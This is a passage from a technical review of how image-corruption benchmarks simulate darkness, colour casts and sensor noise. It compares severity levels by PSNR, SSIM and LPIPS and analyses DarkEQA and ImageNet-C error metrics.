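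Other collections of distortions fill some of these gaps. Many come from research on image quality, where people or models rate how bad a picture looks. *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* (2026), a paper on finding faults in user-generated pictures, darkens in two ways. It subtracts a constant (0.25 or 0.40 from each channel, or 0.30 or 0.45 from the HSV value), or it raises the values to a power (3.38 or 4.68 on the channels, 3.51 or 5.2 on the HSV value). It also weakens contrast, either by scaling it down to 27% or 9%, or with a curve:

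$$x' = \frac{1}{1 + (m/x)^f},$$

where $m$ is the image's mean and $f$ is 0.42 or 0.30. The next table compares the strongest channel versions with ImageNet-C's level 5 and with a real loss of light, for a picture with a mean of 0.45. The last row assumes the 1/2.2 gamma curve.

| Operation | Black (0) | Shadow (0.05) | Mid-grey (0.5) | White (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, level 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
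| Contrast, level 5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Contrast curve, $f = 0.30$ | 0 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Subtracting 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Power of 4.68 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1 |
| An eighth of the light (3 EV less) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Neither darkening method behaves like a loss of light. Subtraction turns everything below 0.40 black and permanently erases the differences there, though adding the constant back restores the rest. Subtracting from each channel also distorts colours, which the HSV version avoids. Raising values to a power leaves white at full brightness but pushes the midtones towards black, so the picture looks harsh as well as underexposed. The inverse power would undo this completely in exact arithmetic, but in an 8-bit file the 68 darkest of the 256 levels all round to zero.

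A simple loss of light multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, so dividing by that factor restores the image, apart from rounding. In a real photograph taken in dim light, this correction also amplifies the noise. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) introduces a benchmark that applies 17 corruptions, including changes of lightness, to RAW images.

The image-quality suites also have gentler versions. *DeepFL-IQA* (2020) describes brighten and darken operations that adjust luminance along a curve that leaves the extremes fixed. If the curve is smooth, little information is lost except to rounding. The paper's mean shift adds one constant to every channel and truncates the result. Adding 0.5 to the earlier dark brown gives (0.7, 0.6, 0.55), a washed-out beige, whereas ImageNet-C's brightness corruption gives a strong orange-brown. For contrast, the paper uses an S-shaped curve.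 If the curve is steep in the middle, it raises contrast in the midtones, which ImageNet-C never does, and reduces it in the shadows and highlights.

Two further faults arise inside the camera. If the ISP subtracts too small a black level, a constant remains in every reading and makes the shadows grey, which can be corrected by subtracting that constant later. Subtracting too much sets the darkest readings to zero, and they cannot be recovered. An error in gamma correction raises or lowers the tones like the power curve above and is equally reversible.

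### Uneven and coloured light

These operations apply the same change across the whole image. *Smart, Deep Copy-Paste* (2019), a paper on pasting objects convincingly into photographs, shifts brightness by up to ±0.5, scales contrast by 0.5 to 1.5, and changes hue and saturation at random. It argues that a convolutional network easily learns to reverse such global changes with a suitable scaling and bias, so it also adds shading that varies across the image, starting from two differently altered copies of it. The argument is plausible for brightness and contrast as long as few pixel values are clipped, but a change of hue mixes the colour channels, and reversing it takes more than a scaling and bias.

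The simplest uneven fault is lens shading. If the ISP fails to compensate for the darker corners, each pixel in linear light becomes

$$x' = g(r)\,x,$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre and $g$ falls from 1 towards the edge. One scaling for the whole picture can't repair that, but dividing by $g(r)$ can, because the pattern belongs to the lens and is the same in every photograph at the same settings. The division also amplifies the noise in the corners.

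A cast shadow multiplies the brightness of one region by a factor below 1, and the region's outline depends on the scene. Most of the information inside a moderate shadow survives, but correcting for the shadow requires knowing where it is, and a dark patch in a photograph might equally be dark paint. Shadows also add edges that don't belong to any object. Jin and colleagues chose a task where these problems matter, in which the robot hangs a dark ring on a Y-shaped stand under light from the front, rear, left or right. Both objects cast pronounced shadows, and a robot that misreads the shadows may grip the ring in the wrong place.

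Colour temperature is the scale from warm, orange light to cool, bluish light. Changing it multiplies each channel by its own gain, $x'_k = g_k x$ in linear light. Dividing by the gains undoes it, which is what white balance does, but the camera has to estimate them from the picture. A common family of methods, Shades of Gray, takes

$$\hat{g}_k \propto \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{i,k}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

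where the sum runs over the picture's $n$ pixels. With $\rho = 1$ this assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey; with a very large $\rho$, that the brightest values in the three channels come from something white. Cui and colleagues have a network choose $\rho$ for each image. The grey assumption fails on a photograph of a lawn, where the method mistakes the green of the grass for green light and removes it.

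Strongly coloured light destroys information that no later correction can restore. Under a purely red lamp, the green and blue gains are zero, so a red cube and a white one look almost the same and a green cube looks nearly black. Jin and colleagues had their robot stack red, green and blue cubes in a fixed order under red, green and blue lamps. They report that a cube can become almost imperceptible when the light matches its colour.

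### How strong the levels are

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied operations from ImageNet-C, image-quality research and simulated camera faults to photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, and measured the PSNR at each level. A PSNR of 20 dB means that the root-mean-square change in pixel values is a tenth of the full range, and the change doubles with every 6 dB drop in PSNR.

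| Operation (PSNR in dB) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-C contrast | 16.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet-C saturate | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Brighten (image quality) | 29.3 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Darken (image quality) | 36.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 12.4 |
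| Gamma fault (camera) | 14.5 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| White-balance fault (camera) | 29.9 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 27.3 |

The same level can change an image by very different amounts depending on the corruption. The white-balance fault at level 5 alters pixels about half as much as ImageNet-C's brightness corruption does at level 1. The gamma fault is mildest at level 2, presumably because its exponent passes close to the correct value at that level.

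PSNR understates how much contrast is lost at higher severity levels. It falls by only 4 dB from level 1 to level 5, because it depends on how much of each pixel's deviation from the mean is removed, and that share grows only from 60% to 95%. Meanwhile, the remaining contrast shrinks to an eighth of its level 1 value. LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to the original and corrupted images, rises from 0.17 to 0.60 and seems a better guide here.

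In the brighten and darken rows, brightening changes the pixels about twice as much as darkening at levels 1 to 3, and it is still stronger at level 5. If a detector loses more accuracy to brighten than to darken at the same level, the larger pixel change may be the whole explanation. A fairer test of which direction harms a model more compares each level of brighten with the next level of darken: 29.3 dB against 30.0, 23.5 against 24.0, 17.6 against 18.0 and 13.0 against 12.4. Becker and colleagues provide software that can match operations by measured strength, but they test their detectors at the original levels.

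The mismatch may come from the suite's design. *DeepFL-IQA* used a small set of images to set the strengths of its distortions so that the expected quality rating would fall evenly from excellent to bad. If the versions that Becker and colleagues measured keep to that design, people tolerate a larger pixel change when a picture gets brighter. The brighten and darken figures fall steadily and look sound, but some other rows for the same suite look like software faults. For example, a linear contrast change scores 0.9 dB at levels 1, 2 and 4, which would mean an average change of about 90% of the full range.

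Two corruptions with the same PSNR can change the light by different amounts. Under the 1/2.2 curve, raising a mid-grey from 0.5 to 0.75 corresponds to 1.3 EV more light, while lowering it to 0.25 corresponds to 2.2 EV less. PSNR also doesn't measure how much of the damage is permanent. Insufficient and excessive black-level subtraction have PSNRs within 0.3 dB of each other at every severity level, although only excessive subtraction erases the deepest shadows.

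## Simulating dim light and sensor noise from camera physics

Scaling down the pixel values of a finished picture darkens it and reduces the noise by the same factor, so the picture is no grainier relative to its brightness. But when a camera takes a picture in a dim room, shot noise makes up a larger share of what it records.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures that share. It divides a pixel's average reading by the standard deviation of the reading. If a pixel collects $N$ electrons on average and the electronics add read noise with a standard deviation of $r$ electrons, then

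$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}.$$

For a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average, shot noise has a variance of $N$ and read noise has a variance of $r^2$. The two noises are independent, so their variances add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is $N/\sqrt{N + r^2}$. With 1,000 electrons and a read noise of 5 electrons, the ratio is $1000/\sqrt{1025}$, or about 31. At six EV lower, the same pixel gets 1/64 of the light, which is 15.6 electrons, and the ratio falls to $15.6/\sqrt{40.6}$, or about 2.5.

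Shot noise alone would have left a ratio of 4.0, and read noise accounts for the rest of the drop. Halving the light divides the ratio by about 1.4 when the signal is far above 25 electrons ($r^2$), and by 2 when it is far below. The ratio therefore falls faster as the scene gets darker, and scaling a finished file cannot reproduce this effect.

### Back to RAW and forward again

A physical simulation has to return to the RAW image, where the light is still proportional to the values, and add the noise there. Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues (2018), in *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising*, developed a widely used method for this return trip. Their aim was to train denoising software, and *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising* starts from ordinary Flickr photographs, turns them back into approximate RAW images and adds shot and read noise. A full simulation of a dim scene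 has six steps:

1. Undo the ISP. For a plain gamma curve, a file value $x$ becomes $\ell = x^{2.2}$ in linear light. The program also reverses the colour correction and the white balance, and discards two of the three colours at every pixel, as the sensor's filters would.
2. Reduce the light by $\Delta$ EV: $\ell' = 2^{-\Delta}\,\ell$.
3. Draw a photon count for every pixel: $N \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(E\ell')$, where $E$ is the number of electrons that full white stands for.
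4. Read out the sensor: $D = KN + n_{\text{read}} + n_{\text{row}} + n_{q}$. Here $K$ is the gain, and the other terms are read, row and quantization noise. Rounding shifts a reading by at most half a digital step either way.
5. Amplify the result to the brightness that the final picture should have. The SNR stays the same.
6. Run the ISP forward, with white balance, colour interpolation, colour correction and tone curve, and round to 8 bits.

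Suppose a white pixel corresponds to 1,000 electrons. A mid-grey of 0.5 in the file is only 22% of white in linear light, so it corresponds to 218 electrons and has an SNR of 14. Six EV lower, the same grey has 3.4 electrons and an SNR of 0.6. At this exposure, a white wall is still visible through the grain, but a single pixel of a grey sofa in front of it carries almost no information.

The first step is the least certain because it relies on a guess about how the camera processed the image. *BurstGP* (2026), a paper on combining bursts of RAW frames, models the ISP as white-balance gains followed by clipping, a gamma of 2.2 and then a cubic tone curve. A common cubic is $3y^2 - 2y^3$, which darkens shadows and brightens highlights. A shadow value of 0.05 corresponds to about 1.2% of the light of white if the camera applied this curve, but 0.14% if it used gamma alone. Assuming the curve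 therefore gives that shadow about nine times as many photons, which greatly changes its noise, although mid-grey is the same under both assumptions.

Some information is lost whatever the program assumes. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) points out that after gamma compression and rounding, all the values from 16,313 to 16,383 in a 14-bit RAW image become the file's maximum. Clipping does more damage, for example when a window is four times too bright for the original exposure and comes out white. A real photograph taken 2 EV darker would show the view outside, but a simulation that starts from the file can only produce a flat grey patch. The noise in the original photograph also remains after the processing is reversed, and the simulation treats it as part of the scene.

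### Testing the noise model on real photographs

Step 4 includes more kinds of noise than most earlier simulations did. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020) measured them on real cameras in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*. With the lens cap on, in a dark room and at the shortest exposure, a camera records only noise from its own electronics. The average of each row in such a frame gives the row noise, and subtracting it leaves the read noise. Evenly lit frames are used to measure the gain.

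The read noise had more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, so Wei and colleagues modelled it with the Tukey lambda distribution, which has an adjustable shape. In one example, this raised the fit ($R^2$) from 0.886 to 0.972. Their 2021 version also gives the read noise a colour bias, an average offset that differs between colour channels. Some noise models, such as that of Mohammadi and colleagues, still use a normal distribution for read noise.

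To see whether these refinements matter, Wei and colleagues trained the same denoising network on several versions of simulated noise and tested each trained network on real dark RAW photographs. The table lists the PSNR of the denoised pictures against long exposures of the same scenes, for photographs taken at 1/100 and 1/300 of the reference exposure.

| Noise used in training | 1/100 of the exposure (dB) | 1/300 of the exposure (dB) |
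|---|---|---|
| Normal read noise only | 36.10 | 30.99 |
| Plus shot noise, approximated as normal | 37.08 | 31.87 |
| Plus shot noise, true Poisson | 38.31 | 33.37 |
| Same, with long-tailed read noise | 39.10 | 35.69 |
| Plus row noise | 39.23 | 36.01 |
| Plus rounding | 39.27 | 36.30 |
| Real pairs of dark and bright photographs | 38.60 | 36.29 |

At 1/300 of the exposure, the full simulation trains a denoiser as well as real photographs do. Modelling the long-tailed read noise gives the largest gain at this exposure, 2.3 dB, while modelling row noise and rounding adds about 0.3 dB each. This is good evidence for the noise model, though only for RAW images and carefully measured cameras. Wei and colleagues also photographed ten indoor scenes with four cameras. On the Sony and the Nikon, their model beat the simpler mixture of shot noise and normal read noise by 1.5 to 4.4 dB. On the two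 Canons, the simpler mixture was slightly better in three of four tests. The benefit of the extra noise terms therefore depends on the camera, and a benchmark that uses one camera's settings simulates only that camera.

### How the ISP turns grain into blotches

Even perfectly simulated RAW noise looks different after the ISP processes it. The ISP first interpolates the missing colours. The simplest method fills in a missing green value with the average of the four measured greens around it, so its noise is half as large as theirs and has a correlation of 0.5 with each. A missing red midway between two measured reds is their average, and its noise has a correlation of 0.71 with that of either one. ImageNet-C's noise, by contrast, is uncorrelated between neighbouring pixels.

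Denoising further correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels. A crude denoiser that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third, but adjacent pixels then share six of their nine readings, so their errors have a correlation of 0.67. This removes the fine grain but leaves patches several pixels wide that are slightly too bright, too dark or too red. Real denoisers adapt to edges and often smooth colour more than brightness, which leaves broad blotches of colour.

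Shrinking an image reduces these blotches much less than it reduces grain. Averaging 7 × 7 blocks divides independent noise by 7, but divides the noise left after the 3 × 3 denoiser by only 2.7. A test that adds independent grain to a large photograph before resizing it may therefore underestimate how much a noisy camera would corrupt the network's input.

The ISP also changes which tones are noisiest. In RAW values, bright areas have the most shot noise. The gamma curve, which is steep in the shadows and flat in the highlights, nearly evens this out, and read noise then makes the shadows noisier than the highlights. In the example with 1,000 electrons for white and a read noise of 5, the spread in the finished file (before any denoising) is about 0.015 for white, 0.016 for mid-grey and 0.023 for a dark grey of 0.2. ImageNet-C's shot noise has the opposite pattern, with 2.2 times as much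 spread in white as in that dark grey, because its counts come from values that already have the tone curve applied.

At level 5 of ImageNet-C's shot noise, full white corresponds to three counts, which gives it an SNR of 1.7. If a camera's white normally corresponds to 1,000 electrons, its exposure would have to fall by 8.4 EV to match this. The corrupted image stays about as bright as the original, apart from clipping in the highlights. A camera on automatic exposure also produces a bright, grainy picture in dim light, as long as it can raise its gain enough to compensate. The corruption roughly imitates such a photograph, but not one that comes out dark.

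### 3D Common Corruptions

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to close some of these gaps. It defines 20 corruptions, most of which use the three-dimensional shape of the scene, but the noise corruptions are among the few that don't. Low-light noise lowers the pixel intensities and then adds a mixture of Poisson and Gaussian noise. ISO noise keeps the Poisson part fixed and increases the Gaussian part with each severity level, which imitates worsening electronics under constant light. As the paper describes them, both work on pixel intensities without converting back to RAW, so the noise in neighbouring pixels stays independent.

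To create the lighting corruptions, Kar and colleagues place new lamps in a 3D model of the scene with Blender, a graphics program, and compute the light that reaches each surface. "Flash" puts a lamp at the camera, "shadow" puts one at random places outside the camera's view, and "multi-illumination" uses several lamps of different strengths. Nearby objects thus get more light than distant ones, and objects cast correctly shaped shadows. The original photograph's shadows presumably remain on the model's surfaces, so the result may contain shadows from lights that are no longer the main source.

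The starter dataset applies 14 of the corruptions at five levels to 16,000 indoor images, producing about a million images. Kar and colleagues set the levels with SSIM, an index of how similar two images are in local brightness, contrast and structure. Corruptions with a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, have the same average SSIM as that counterpart at each level, and the others stay in a similar range. This makes levels more comparable than in ImageNet-C, although equal SSIM doesn't mean an equal loss of light.

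Most of the experiments test networks that estimate depth or surface normals (the direction each surface faces). The next table gives the average surface-normal error, multiplied by 100, for a transformer trained on Omnidata, a large mixed dataset. "2D" refers to ImageNet-C's corruptions and "3D" to the new ones.

| Training | Error on 2D corruptions | Error on 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Omnidata only | 6.43 | 6.13 |
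| Plus 2D corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 |
| Plus 2D and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 |

The first network made slightly smaller errors on the new 3D corruptions than on the old 2D ones, so the new ones were not harder in themselves. They are useful because training on the 2D corruptions transferred poorly to them, cutting the error by 0.65 on the 2D set but by only 0.19 on the 3D set. Adding 3D blur, camera motion and lighting to the training lowered both errors by about 0.5. Some of the gain on the 3D set comes from training on the kinds of corruption used in the test, but that does not as easily explain why the 2D error fell just as much.

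Kar and colleagues' tests of classifiers on ImageNet support the same conclusion. ANT, a method that trains against noise, had a lower mean corruption error on ImageNet-C than AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, but the two were about equal on the 3D corruptions. ImageNet-C includes three noise corruptions, which would favour ANT.

Kar and colleagues compared their pictures with ones from Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, and found a correlation of 0.80 between a network's errors on the two. The test covered only defocus, not the realism of the lighting or noise. The averages in the table mix lighting and noise with blur, fog and video compression, so they don't show how much of the loss is due to light.

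### DarkEQA

*DarkEQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about dark rooms to test how well vision-language models (VLMs) could serve household robots at night. The benchmark again simulates noise in RAW. Park, Ha and colleagues took 3,911 frames, rendered from 3D scans along walks through 52 indoor scenes, and used fixed rules to generate about 9,400 question-image pairs from the scans' labels and depths. The multiple-choice questions cover the type of room, whether it suits a purpose such as sleeping, whether an object is present, what colour an object is and which object is closest. For questions about the closest object, the rules require a minimum depth gap between the two closest objects so that the answer is clear.

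Each frame comes at five levels of darkness, with and without noise. The noise-free version follows steps 1, 2 and 6 above with a plain gamma curve. The next table lists the light lost and the 8-bit value to which white falls. For reference, the last two columns show what the sensor in the earlier example (1,000 electrons for white, read noise of 5) would record in a scene that dim.

| Level | Light lost (EV) | White in the file | Electrons at white | SNR at white |
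|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | 255 | 1,000 | 31 |
| L1 | 2 | 136 | 250 | 15 |
| L2 | 4 | 72 | 62.5 | 6.7 |
| L3 | 6 | 39 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 24 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| L5 | 9 | 15 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

At L5, an 8-bit file has only 16 possible values per channel, from 0 to 15. On an ordinary screen it looks black.

The noisy version uses the unprocessing method of Brooks and colleagues and the four noise terms of Wei and colleagues, but applies the steps in an odd order. According to the paper, the program divides the signal by a random factor between 100 and 300, draws the Poisson counts and multiplies the signal back up. It then adds read noise, row noise and rounding, and darkens the picture last. If the code matches this description, every level would get the same range of shot noise, equivalent to a loss of 6.6 to 8.2 EV, even though the paper describes the noise as level-dependent. L1 would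 be far too grainy for a scene that has lost 2 EV, and L5 would not be grainy enough. Read noise would also be 100 to 300 times weaker relative to the picture than in Wei and colleagues' procedure, because they add it before the amplification rather than after.

As described, the forward ISP also leaves out the tone curve that the program undid at the start. Noisy pictures would then have lighter shadows and duller highlights than their noise-free versions, in addition to the noise.

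Park and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and six open VLMs with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the LLaVA, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families. They also tested the open models on pictures first processed by DarkIR, a network that brightens and cleans dark photographs. The next table shows the six open models' average accuracy in per cent. On the original frames, the average is 73.0%.

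| Pictures | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 72.7 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 47.8 |
| Dark, enhanced | 70.9 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| Dark and noisy | 66.7 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 37.4 |
| Dark and noisy, enhanced | 62.0 | 57.4 | 53.9 | 58.7 | 61.5 |

Down to 4 EV, darkness alone barely lowers scores, but at L5 it lowers them by 25 points. Noise lowers them by another 6 points at L1 and 10 or 11 at L4 and L5. Noise therefore causes nearly all of the loss at the mild levels, but most of the loss at L5 comes from darkness. GPT-4o, tested only on noisy pictures without enhancement, fell from 74.8% to 59.3% at L5, a smaller drop than any open model's. Larger models were not reliably more robust, since Qwen3-VL-32B ended at 31.5%, eleven points below the 8-billion-parameter version.

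In the second row, enhancing a noise-free L5 picture brings the average back up from 47.8% to 68.9%. Most of the information needed to answer was therefore still in those 16 levels, but the VLMs failed to use it until another network had brightened the picture.

With noise, enhancement lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 points at L1 to L3 and raises it by 7 points at L4 and 24 at L5. Park and colleagues suspect that DarkIR works better at certain levels of degradation. That fits the dip in the middle, but the simulation probably also contributes to the recovery at L5. Accuracy on the enhanced L5 images is almost as high as on the enhanced L1 images, which would be surprising if the darkest images really had an SNR below 1, but expected if both sets had the same noise before darkening. Enhancement may help a robot much less in a room that has truly lost 9 EV than it did on these simulated images.

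It would also need a way to detect when to leave the enhancer off. *TorchAdapt* (2025) reports a similar problem with methods that assume dim light: they can do worse than an unadapted baseline on well-lit images.

Park and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the questions without the images, to test how well a model could guess from the wording alone. At L5, some of the VLMs did worse with the noisy image than GPT-4 did with no image. On average, the VLMs also did worse than GPT-4 on room types at L5 and on colours at L4 and L5. Park and colleagues compare the colour result to human night vision, in which the colour-sensitive cone cells contribute little. The resemblance is loose, because an image file stores its three colour channels equally well at any brightness until rounding merges their values.

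Another concern is that the frames are rendered rather than taken by a camera. The program reverses the processing that an imagined camera would have applied, and the paper leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The general finding doesn't depend on this method alone, however. *EgoNight*, a benchmark of 3,658 questions about 90 first-person videos, pairs day and night footage and also finds substantial drops in performance at night.

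## How damage is measured, and what image classifiers lose

DarkEQA reports plain accuracy, which shows how much worse a model does on dark images. Results on ImageNet-C usually come as a ratio to AlexNet's errors. The ratio is convenient for comparing networks, but it obscures how much more harm noise does than a change in lighting.

### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich test a classifier $f$ on a corruption $c$ at each severity level $s$ and record its top-1 error, $E^f_{s,c}$. The corruption error (CE) is the sum over the five levels, divided by AlexNet's sum:

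$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

A model with a CE of 100% makes as many mistakes as AlexNet, and one with a CE of 50% makes half as many. The average of the 15 CEs is the mean corruption error (mCE). Papers usually leave out the percent sign.

The paper also lists AlexNet's average error for each corruption, so a reader can convert any CE back into an error rate. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6% and ResNet-50's CE is 80, so ResNet-50's average error is 0.80 × 88.6, or about 71%. The last column of the next table is calculated the same way.

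| Corruption | AlexNet's average error (%) | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| All 15 corruptions | 78.9 | 76.7 (mCE) | 61 |

ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images. Gaussian noise triples that error rate, reduced contrast multiplies it by 2.5, and brightness raises it by only about a third. The corresponding corruption errors (CEs) of 80, 71 and 57 are much closer together because each is divided by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, and AlexNet also does far worse under noise than under brightness. CEs therefore measure how far a network has improved on AlexNet for each corruption and can't be used to rank corruptions by the damage they do.

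Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal weights in the mCE. Cutting the error under brightness by 10 percentage points lowers the mCE by 1.2, but the same cut under Gaussian noise lowers it by only 0.75. The highest possible CE, which a classifier would get by misclassifying every image, is 113 for Gaussian noise and 177 for brightness.

### Relative corruption error

A network with few clean errors can have a low CE even if its accuracy collapses under corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second ratio, which compares only the rise in error above the clean error:

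$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

The printed formula lacks the inner brackets, so a literal reading would subtract the clean error only once from the sum of the five errors. The published results show that it should be subtracted from each of the five. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47.0 points on average and AlexNet's by 45.1, a ratio of 104%, which matches the paper's figure. Subtracting only once would give 83%.

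ResNet-50's relative CE is 104 for Gaussian noise, 107 for both shot and impulse noise, 89 for contrast and 62 for brightness. The brightness figure is the most sensitive to small changes in error, because AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points under that corruption. One extra point of error adds almost 8 to a network's relative CE for brightness and about 2 for Gaussian noise.

Subtracting clean error also penalises accurate networks. A classifier that made no mistakes on clean images and got half of the noisy ones wrong would have a relative CE of 111, because its error would rise by 50 percentage points. It would count as less robust than AlexNet, which gets only 11% of the noisy images right. An alternative measure is the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 11.4%, so it keeps 20%, while ResNet-50's falls from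 76.1% to 29.1%, so it keeps 38%. ResNet-50 is therefore nearly twice as robust as AlexNet by this measure, but slightly less robust by relative CE.

### Other scores under the same name

"mCE" can mean either an error measured relative to AlexNet's or a plain average error. *VITA* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training with altered images, uses the first for ImageNet-C and the second for the CIFAR versions. Its ordinarily trained ResNeXt has an mCE of 27.5 on CIFAR-10-C, meaning it gets 27.5% of the corrupted images wrong. That figure can't be meaningfully compared with ResNet-50's 76.7 on ImageNet-C.

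*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the ratio but replaces AlexNet with a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. A model that scores 100 makes as many errors as that version of CLIP, which is a much higher standard than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the CE becomes the average error.

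Some papers test only at level 5, the highest severity. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), which adapts a trained model to the test images, uses level 5 unless otherwise stated. A network with 30% accuracy at level 5 can be more robust than one with 40% accuracy averaged over all five levels.

### What a severity level amounts to

Adding up five levels makes sense within one corruption. To compare noise with lighting, one also needs to know how strong each level is. The PSNR measurements by Becker and colleagues cover the noises as well as the lighting changes. The formula for PSNR is

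$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}\left(\text{mean of }(x'-x)^2\right),$$

with pixel values from 0 to 1. The next table gives the results for the four noises, with the brightness corruption for comparison.

| PSNR (dB) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Shot noise | 22.1 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Impulse noise | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
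| Speckle noise | 23.3 | 20.9 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are similar in strength, especially at level 5, where they differ by less than 0.2 dB. Impulse noise is about 2 dB stronger than the other two at levels 1 and 2, which may partly explain why ResNet-50 makes the most mistakes on it. Speckle noise is the weakest at every level.

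According to the recipe, Gaussian noise without clipping would produce a mean squared change of $\sigma^2$ and a PSNR of $-20\log_{10}\sigma$. The measured PSNRs are higher than this, by 0.4 dB at level 1 and 2.2 dB at level 5. A higher PSNR means less change, as expected if clipping removes part of the noise.

The size of the gap fits as well. Assume that the tones of the photographs are spread evenly from black to white. A draw of size $t$ changes a value by $t$, unless the value is closer than that to the end of the range, in which case it stops there. For draws up to 1, the squared change averaged over all tones is then $t^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}t^3$. Averaging this over the normal distribution gives approximately

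$$\sigma^2\,(1 - 1.06\,\sigma).$$

| Gaussian noise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| PSNR without clipping (dB) | 21.9 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| PSNR with clipping, even tones (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Measured PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |

Clipping therefore accounts for the whole difference. Impulse noise involves no clipping, so it can be used to test separately the assumption that tones are evenly spread. A replaced value $x$ moves by $x$ if it turns black and by $1-x$ if it turns white. If tones are evenly spread, the mean squared move is 1/3, and the PSNR should be $10\log_{10}(3/p)$, where $p$ is the share of values replaced. This matches the measurements to about 0.01 dB at every level.

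The brightness corruption changes pixels more than Gaussian noise does at all five severity levels. At level 5, the root-mean-square change is 0.34 for brightness and 0.29 for noise. Yet ResNet-50's average error is 32% under brightness and 71% under Gaussian noise. The error rates come from ImageNet and the pixel changes from PSNRs on COCO, but a different set of photographs is unlikely to reverse the order at every level. Unequal severity, measured by pixel change, therefore can't explain why noise does more harm.

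The contrast corruption changes pixels more than Gaussian noise does at the three lower severity levels and less at the two higher ones, so the difference between their average errors (61% for contrast and 71% for Gaussian noise) is harder to interpret.

LPIPS, the measure based on a neural network's responses, comes closer to ranking the corruptions by classifier error. It rises from 0.33 to 0.66 for Gaussian noise and is higher for noise than for contrast at every level. This is partly expected, since both LPIPS and the classifiers' errors depend on how a neural network responds to grain.

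Becker and colleagues also report SSIM, which compares small windows of the two images. For a window with means $\mu$ and $\mu'$, variances $v$ and $v'$, and covariance $w$, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + C_1)(2w + C_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1)(v+v'+C_2)},$$

where $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$ keep the fraction stable. An SSIM of 1 means that the windows are identical, so the paper lists 1 − SSIM as the damage. Level 5 Gaussian noise scores only 0.067 and level 5 contrast 0.176, which would make contrast the more harmful of the two.

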